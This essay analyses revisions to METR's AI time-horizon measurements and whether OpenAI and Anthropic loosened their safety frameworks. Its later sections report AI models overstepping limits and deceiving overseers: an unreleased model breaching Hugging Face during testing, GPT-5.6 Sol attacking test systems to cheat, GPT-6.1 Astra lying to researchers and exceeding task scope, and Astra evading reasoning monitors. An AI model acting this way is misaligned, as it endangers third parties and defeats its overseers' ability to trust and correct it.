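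The new version has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. This made the results for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the rest would take, so part of the extra precision depends on those estimates being right.

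METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 old-version models on the new version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others were far behind the best models when they came out, so they were unlikely to affect the trend. The results below are for seven models with published horizons on both versions.

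| Model | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

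No single link factor fits these models. The geometric mean of the seven ratios is about 0.97, so the average change is small. But applying that factor to every model would give the November version of GPT-4 a horizon of 8.2 minutes, more than twice the measured result, and GPT-5 a horizon of 133 minutes, far below the measured 214.

A link based on similar models would be more plausible. Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes on the old version, and METR did not backfill it. The three models closest to it in the table, Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5, have ratios between 1.18 and 1.55, which would put Grok 4 between 129 and 169 minutes, still between o3 and GPT-5. But three models are a weak basis for a link, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 1.07 would put Grok 4 at 117 minutes, just below o3.

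The ratios may differ partly because equal ratios don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used the results to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes people, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

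Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in the flat region. If tasks of 4 and 8 minutes are about equally hard for a model, a small change in its success rate can move its horizon between 4 and 8 minutes. The 57% fall may therefore reflect a fairly small difference in how the model did on the two sets of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian use item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that jointly estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. These methods can also link tests that share tasks or models, without assuming a constant ratio. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks in this way, but its units have no everyday meaning, whereas a time horizon is measured in minutes or hours.

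### Two answers about the speed of progress

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old version to 131 on the new one, equivalent to annual growth rising from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A constant link factor would have left the doubling time unchanged, but the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, making the trend steeper. The two estimates use slightly different sets of models, which may also have contributed.

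The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems. As METR points out, the interval accounts for the variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share many tasks. Their results should therefore agree more closely than those from two independent samples.

METR acknowledges that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the new set an improvement and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". The fall from 165 to 131 days is therefore not evidence that AI progress sped up in January, since it came mostly from measuring the same models again.

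A reader could easily mistake the effect of the revision for news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the update, reported that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and called the faster estimates the most relevant news. Much of that acceleration was already visible on the old version, where the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The new version shortened the doubling time to 89 days, which made the acceleration look larger.

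The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR calculated this by stitching the two versions together, using old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new results for later models. This amounts to a link factor of 1 for the three oldest models. They strongly influence the slope because they are so much older than the others, and their results could not change because the old ones were reused. If the new version would have lowered their horizons, as it did GPT-4's, a full backfill would have shown faster growth since 2019. The two long-run figures therefore agree partly because of the stitching. The stitched points also fit a straight line slightly less well.

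### Separating new software from new tasks

METR switched from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect when it changed the tasks. To separate the effects of the two changes, it used both programs to run five models on the old tasks and three of those models on the new tasks. The results for those three, in minutes, were as follows.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
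|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The choice between Vivaria and Inspect made very little difference on the new tasks. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 17% shorter with Inspect than with Vivaria, and GPT-4o's was 35% shorter. METR compared each model's success rates task by task and found that both had done significantly better with Vivaria. It suspects Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them slightly better.

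METR ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on the old tasks. Its time horizon rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, although its success rates with the two did not differ significantly. Horizons can evidently change a lot by chance alone.

METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes. This is well supported for o3, because its horizon rose from 94 to 116 minutes when only the tasks changed. It is less clear for GPT-4o, because changing the software alone shortened its horizon about as much as changing the tasks alone. Inspect can't have caused the 35% fall in the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR had run that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI retired it.

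METR also published the data for both versions, so readers can further isolate the effect of the new tasks by comparing models on just the tasks that stayed the same.

### The regularization error

The error that METR fixed on March 3, 2026, was in the calculation, so correcting it required no new runs. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

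where h is again the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The calculation should have picked the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely, with less weight for each task in a large family of similar ones.

Instead, the software looked for the values that gave the highest result for

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the runs. Subtracting β² is a form of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values. Here it favored a small β, and so a shallow curve. METR kept the formula but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

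A shallow curve inflates the horizons of strong models because most of the tasks are shorter than those horizons. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and the curve passes through that point. The 50% horizon is then 9^(1/β) hours, which is 9 hours if β is 1 and 11.5 hours if the penalty reduces β to 0.9. For a weak model that completes 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2.

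The error therefore stretched the series at both ends, so a single link factor would not have corrected it either. But METR still had the runs and could refit the curve for every model. Evaluators who keep their raw results can recalculate old scores with little extra work when the calculation changes, but they have to run the models again when the tasks change.

### Twelve hours or seven

After the fix, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and she took the result as a sign that her prediction was too conservative. But she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test had few long tasks and the model had nearly saturated it.

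METR then examined how much the result depended on its own choices. This resembled a multiverse analysis, though it did not cover every combination.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| One steepness for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
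| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The standard method gives each model its own steepness. This makes it sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the model's curve. METR tested the alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. Using one steepness for all models gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared steepness beat the standard method on all but one of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. This is a good reason to prefer a shared steepness, whether the resulting horizon is long or short.

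The adjustment for task lengths addresses a different problem, which is error in the lengths themselves. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that seem longest, so a model that completes them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to no error. The procedure is fragile, and METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

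The fall to about seven hours comes from dropping the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, which an evaluator might do to guard against contamination. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of the difference came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time.

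Memorization would explain such a jump, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The tasks involve optimizing something, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. If its successes were genuine, excluding them would remove real evidence of ability. METR kept the public tasks in its main result and also published the figure without them. METR thinks the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

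Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon. Someone who wanted to play down AI progress could therefore have picked one that lowered the 50% horizon and given a respectable reason. They could also have compared figures produced by different methods. The lowest figure in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes, equals the horizon that METR published for Opus 4.5 in January. Comparing the two would suggest that the newer model was no better, but only because one figure excludes public tasks and adjusts for errors in task lengths while the other does neither.

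### Changing setups in model releases

AI developers often change how they run a benchmark without giving it a new version number. For example, Anthropic changed its setup for SWE-bench Verified several times in about a year.

| Model | Setup |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, no planning tool, reasoning turned off |
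| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same as Claude 4, averaged over 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning turned on, averaged over 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 trials |

These changes differ in importance. The 11 missing tasks could have moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by at most 2.2 points. Averaging over 25 trials instead of 5 makes a score more precise but does not tend to raise or lower it. Changing the tools or turning on reasoning is more serious, because it changes the system under test. The Inspect Evals scheme would have required a new comparability number for a similar change to the prompts or time limits. The system card for Opus 4.6 instead put scores from different setups in one table, where only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were comparable.

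OpenAI was more consistent on this benchmark and kept to the same 477 tasks, but it changed its method on AIME, the mathematics test. For o1, it scored the most common of 64 answers to each question, and for o3 the most common of 8. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the voting and let the model use tools, though it warned readers not to compare results with and without tools. Changing the number of votes can raise or lower the expected score because it changes how the answers are aggregated, unlike changing the number of trials averaged.

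Such changes can have innocent reasons. The weeks before a release are hectic, and a technical fault may spoil some planned trials. A developer may also think that a model designed to reason should be tested with reasoning on. But readers can't tell how much of a gain in score comes from the new setup. Rerunning only the previous model under that setup would give a fair comparison. Developers are better placed to do this than METR, which can lose access to a model when its developer withdraws it.

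### Where the time horizon series stands

METR keeps the original results for models from 2019 to November 2025 on its website and shows Time Horizon 1.1 as a separate series. Reporting both lets readers see the revision, but it doesn't extend the range of either test. In May 2026, METR added its warning about results above 16 hours, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol's result was above 16 hours under two of the three ways of treating its cheating runs.

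In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks to extend the range, including some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can check whether a program works, but people have to decide whether a research idea is useful, so adding judgment tasks to a single horizon would change what it measures as well as its range.

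Later that month, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in human completion times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The effect could be much larger if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. An error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This error would largely cancel out when comparing two models on the same version, but not when comparing a model with a human worker.

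The revisions have also become confusing for people who know the series only from the news. Newsroom America reported that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, but the original estimate was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR calculated in January 2026, using the revised tasks and only models released since 2023.

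## New criteria for old claims and safety commitments

METR's revisions changed its figures considerably, but METR had not promised anyone a particular result. Changing a metric is more serious when a claim or promise depends on the old version, especially if whoever made the promise also defines the new version.

### Four elements

Someone moves the goalposts when all of the following are true.

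1. They tied a claim or promise to a criterion.
2. They learned how the criterion came out, or could foresee it.
3. They replaced the criterion.
4. They treated the new verdict as the answer to the original question and did not acknowledge the old one.

The developer is at fault only if all four elements are present. They are all present if the developer, having promised to release a model only if it scores at least 70%, sees a score of 60%, drops the crashed runs and announces that the model passed with 75%.

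| Missing element | What the developer does instead | Why this is not moving the goalposts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or promise | Never names a pass mark, and drops the crashed runs after seeing the results | There is no earlier commitment to escape, though the 75% may still be a result-dependent choice |
| Known or foreseeable result | Drops crashed runs from the rule before testing, with no idea how often the model will crash | The developer can't have chosen the rule for its effect |
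| Replacement | Reports a fail, then argues that the rule was too strict | The old rule still decides the matter |
| Silence about the old verdict | Announces that the model failed at 60% and will be released under a new rule | Readers know both verdicts |

The developer in the last row has still broken a promise. Admitting this is honest, but it doesn't help anyone who was relying on the 70%. Claims are different, because someone who admits that a prediction failed and then makes a better one has done nothing wrong.

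The second element includes foresight because a developer could otherwise escape the charge by changing the rule the day before the test. Foresight is harder to prove than knowledge, so Evans's questions about who made a decision and what they knew are useful here too. The third element includes reinterpretation because reading a rule differently can change the verdict as much as rewriting the rule can.

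### Ad hoc rescue, progress and overfitting

Karl Popper argued that rescuing a theory from a failed test is ad hoc, and so illegitimate, if it makes the theory less testable. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. That was acceptable because they could look for the planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Similarly, if a developer blames the crashes on one faulty machine, others can test that claim by using another machine, but they have no way to test a bare assertion that the crashes don't reflect the model's true ability.

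One objection is that people often can't tell at the time whether a rescue is testable. Popper's own example of a bad rescue was the idea that objects shrink as they move through the ether, which physicists had proposed to explain why an experiment failed to detect the ether. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this idea had testable consequences, and Popper conceded the point.

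Imre Lakatos judged series of revisions instead of single ones. A series is progressive if the new versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if each version only accommodates the latest failure. METR had a progressive reason for preferring one steepness for all models, because a shared steepness better predicted the results on left-out tasks. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit, so the standard never shows when to give up on a degenerating series, which may still recover. Lakatos accepted that people may reasonably stick with such a series as long as they don't deny its poor record, which is close to the fourth element above.

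Neither answer explains why timing should matter. The same results fit a theory equally well whether its author predicted them or built the theory around them. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that timing matters as evidence of overfitting. They use a statistical criterion that estimates how well a model will predict new data:

log-likelihood − k

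The log-likelihood again measures fit to the known data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose someone adds five adjustable exceptions to a rule, which raises the log-likelihood by 3. The score changes by 3 − 5 = −2, so the rule will probably predict new data worse, even though it fits the known data better.

Anyone who can see the rule and the data can do this calculation without knowing when the author saw the data. Timing matters when readers can't see how much the author adjusted the rule. A successful prediction is then a good sign, because an overfitted rule would probably have failed. By this reasoning, readers can judge a new metric on its merits if its author publishes everything they tried. Otherwise, the metric needs to succeed on new results.

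This account is limited because it concerns predictive accuracy, and a pass mark is not a prediction. Future data alone could not show that 60% was the right mark for release and 70% the wrong one. The timing of a change to a promise matters instead because other people have relied on the promise.

### Skeptics and enthusiasts

A skeptic about AI can name a task that supposedly requires real intelligence, watch a machine do it, and then name a harder one. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He changed his criterion after an unwelcome result, but he admitted that he had been wrong, and he had a reason apart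 from the result, because Deep Blue won by searching huge numbers of positions and could do nothing else. He would have been moving the goalposts if he had instead said that chess was never the real test.

Enthusiasts move the goalposts when they cite a benchmark while scores are rising and find fault with it once scores stall. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after scores stalled, but the stall only gave OpenAI a reason to look for faults. The unfair tests it found had been unfair all along.

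If the fault would count against the test whatever the result, the skeptic and the enthusiast have merely learned that the test was poor. They must then also give up the results they liked, because throwing out only the unwelcome ones would be protecting a conclusion. A skeptic who decides that chess doesn't require thought can no longer cite the bad chess of earlier computers as proof that they couldn't think. An enthusiast who drops a benchmark because its tests are faulty must stop citing earlier gains on it or show that those gains survive the correction.

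Some claims have no criterion, so nobody can test them or move their goalposts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) but left the definition to users (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

The main AI companies publish frameworks that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Each company writes the framework that binds it, runs most of the tests and decides when to revise the framework.

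OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version on April 15, 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High capability threshold significantly increases existing risks of such harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat and needs adequate safeguards even during development.

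Several of the changes loosened OpenAI's obligations.

- Persuasion was no longer a tracked risk. OpenAI said it would handle it through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning.
- Nuclear and radiological risks, and parts of what OpenAI had called model autonomy, became "research categories" without High and Critical thresholds.
- OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

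OpenAI justified the first two with five new criteria for tracked risks. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The criteria are sensible, but persuasion fits the last one badly because its effects build up slowly. OpenAI published the criteria and the new list together, so readers can't tell whether it derived the list from the criteria or chose the criteria to fit the list. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing models for their potential to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

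The clause on rivals also drew criticism. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company can use the clause only if it confirms that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Like the clause in the ISCHEMIA protocol, this one specifies a trigger in advance and leaves some choice over the response. Because OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, using it as written would not be moving the goalposts. However, the clause makes the promise weaker from the start.

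OpenAI also made a less visible change to how it tests for dangerous abilities. The 2023 framework called for tests on versions of a model fine-tuned (given extra training) for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 version gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A model tested without such training may appear less dangerous. OpenAI's list of key changes describes its new approach to testing as "more detail" and doesn't mention this difference.

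The revision also required OpenAI to write a report on the safeguards for each dangerous model and to consider the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, could cause harm inside the company. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but argued that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

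OpenAI made these changes a day before it released o3 and o4-mini, so it presumably knew their test results. But the old rule would probably not have blocked a release. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than Medium for persuasion, and the 2023 framework allowed models at that level to be released, so the second element is weak. OpenAI could foresee that a later model might reach High, and it removed the threshold before one did.

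Under the revised framework, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal leaders, makes a recommendation on such changes, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints decides. The board can reverse the decision. The person who decides also appoints the group's members and can act without the group. Nobody in this process has the independence that Evans wanted for changes to a clinical trial.

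### A clarification published with the model

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

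The framework's table of thresholds favors the critics' reading. In the entry for High cybersecurity, the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the risk column, in an explanation of how a model might escape OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company, without making long-range autonomy a condition. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the requirement could be a response only to the risk described beside it.

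OpenAI could instead have accepted that the requirement applied and argued that the model met it. An appendix lists evidence that a model can't act autonomously as one way to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. For that argument, OpenAI would have needed good evidence about autonomy, but Nolan reports that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

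If OpenAI's reading is what the rule always meant, the criterion did not change. If the critics are right, OpenAI failed to comply with the original criterion and replaced it after learning that the model was High. Either way, the timing counts against OpenAI, because it could have clarified an ambiguous rule in 2025, when nobody knew which model the clarification would help.

The dispute also had legal weight because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines for violations. Companies may change their frameworks but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier to ignore a threshold than to lower it in advance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices met such laws, but kept the Preparedness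 Framework as the foundation for those practices.

### Anthropic's security standard before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires a model to have a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) unless Anthropic can show that the model falls well short of certain dangerous abilities. One such ability is giving people with basic technical training significant help to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security part of ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

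Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, and changed a footnote about which attackers the security standard had to stop. Until then, only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" were explicitly excluded among insiders, according to Anthropic's revision log (2026). The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections*, 2025).

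Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that weight theft adds little to the danger that amateurs will build weapons with a model's help. How minor it was depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders, a term that covered people with access to systems that process the weights. Outsiders didn't know that number. Critics also replied that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. A standard that leaves out sophisticated insiders may therefore protect less well against the outsiders it is supposed to stop.

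This case comes closest to moving the goalposts. Anthropic replaced part of the criterion for a promise it had already made, and did so eight days before the launch, when it must have known a good deal about both the model and its own security. It disclosed the new wording but did not say whether its security had met the old one. If it had, the change made no difference to Opus 4, and Anthropic could have removed most of the suspicion by saying so.

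Falling short of the old standard would not necessarily have breached the policy. If Anthropic can't put ASL-3 in place immediately, the policy requires it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic could have kept the old footnote, launched Opus 4 with temporary restrictions, and explained what was missing. Approval of policy changes was somewhat more independent than at OpenAI, since Anthropic's board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

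Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised a second complaint, about Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, before it trained models at ASL-3. By version 2.2, Anthropic promised only to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, and the details of ASL-4 were still to come. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had disclosed this change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not on the page that summarizes each version, so readers had to compare the documents line by line to find it.

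Anthropic had handled an earlier revision better. In October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. One was finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In the same update, it extended the interval to six months because it thought rushing made the tests worse. The change loosened a rule that Anthropic had broken, but readers could see the failure and judge whether the reason was good enough.

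### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached one of its policy's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

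The old policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new one, according to Blockchain News, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a safeguard moves from the first list to the second, Anthropic is no longer committed to it unilaterally. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish detailed safety goals and regular reports on the risks from all its deployed models.

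One of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was that the thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. The problem was real, and Anthropic had reported it before the rewrite. But Anthropic could have made some ambiguous thresholds stricter instead, and the old policy already required it to treat a model as dangerous in doubtful cases unless it could show otherwise.

Opus 4.6 would probably not have put Anthropic in breach of the old policy. Crossing the research threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the risks from misalignment were acceptable. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and that report addressed many of the same questions. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, would have been much harder to comply with because it required security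 strong enough to stop governments from stealing the weights.

Anthropic could foresee that a later model might reach that threshold, so the first three elements are arguably present, but the fourth is not. Anthropic called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and published its reasons, and nobody could have mistaken it for the old promise. People who had relied on the old commitment can fairly blame the company for withdrawing it before it became burdensome, but Anthropic didn't pretend to have met it.

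Some of the smaller revisions that followed are harder to judge. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In version 3.1, five weeks later, Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling the productivity of researchers. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from growth in computing power. An AI that doubled researchers' productivity would then speed up progress by only 50%, so it would reach the threshold only if the threshold referred to productivity.

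Anthropic wrote that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy, which is true if the company had always meant the higher bar. Readers had asked for the clarification, which makes a hidden motive less likely. But as with OpenAI's clarification, only the company knew how its unreleased models compared with each reading. The same is true of version 3.3 in May, which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In both cases, Anthropic could have reported whether the old wording would change the verdict for any of its models.

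Version 3.2, by contrast, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This did not change any thresholds, but it gave people outside management more influence over how Anthropic applies the thresholds.

### Astra and the rule to halt development

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reached Critical, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The rule became relevant in August 2026.

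| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Announced that it would revise the framework, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
| September 1 | Declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
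| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI paused only the development activities that fell short of its new controls (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, but a significant number of other jobs were still on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

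It's unclear whether this broke the rule, because the rule has two gaps. The framework doesn't specify whether OpenAI must halt when it can't rule out Critical but hasn't confirmed it. Under Anthropic's old policy, such doubt counted as a positive result. The framework also doesn't specify what a Critical standard must contain. OpenAI can argue that it specified one on August 7, the day it announced the finding, so that work meeting the new controls could continue. A critic can answer that a reader in 2025 wouldn't have expected a standard written overnight for a model already in training. A promise to halt until a standard exists also gives the company a reason to write one that its model can meet.

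On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the two-part definition of Critical from 2025 and declared that Astra met it. OpenAI kept both the definition and the unwelcome result, so it did not move the goalposts. Its lesser fault was to define something it had left unspecified only after seeing the result. It also did not update the framework first, as it had expected to, and on August 18 it was still writing about the update in the future tense.

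The August changes mostly made OpenAI's rules stricter, partly because an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. This is good evidence that the old rules had a gap. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which a company trying to weaken its commitments would have been unlikely to accept.

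It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of misuse for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which gave the models very hard hacking tasks, Sol tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI's announcement did not give the scores it had required for release, so readers can't tell whether Astra did well enough.

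One of OpenAI's safeguards is to monitor the reasoning that its models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. A rule that requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk leaves OpenAI to decide how much this weakness matters.

Outsiders also questioned who was doing the assessing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the team remained.

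### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. By shelving it, OpenAI gave up a release that, according to Gangwar, people expected to be a major improvement at working without human help.

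OpenAI responded to the unwelcome result by changing its release plan rather than its criterion. It had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It could have called the failed tests unrealistic, or decided that monitoring made up for the model's behavior. The framework would have allowed the second argument, because effective oversight is one accepted way to show that a misaligned model is safe enough.

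The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI applied a fixed standard, because OpenAI did not publish one, and outsiders don't know whether it had set one before testing the model. The decision also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

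The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's safeguards for models its own staff use, and protection against misuse and misalignment among those for models it releases.

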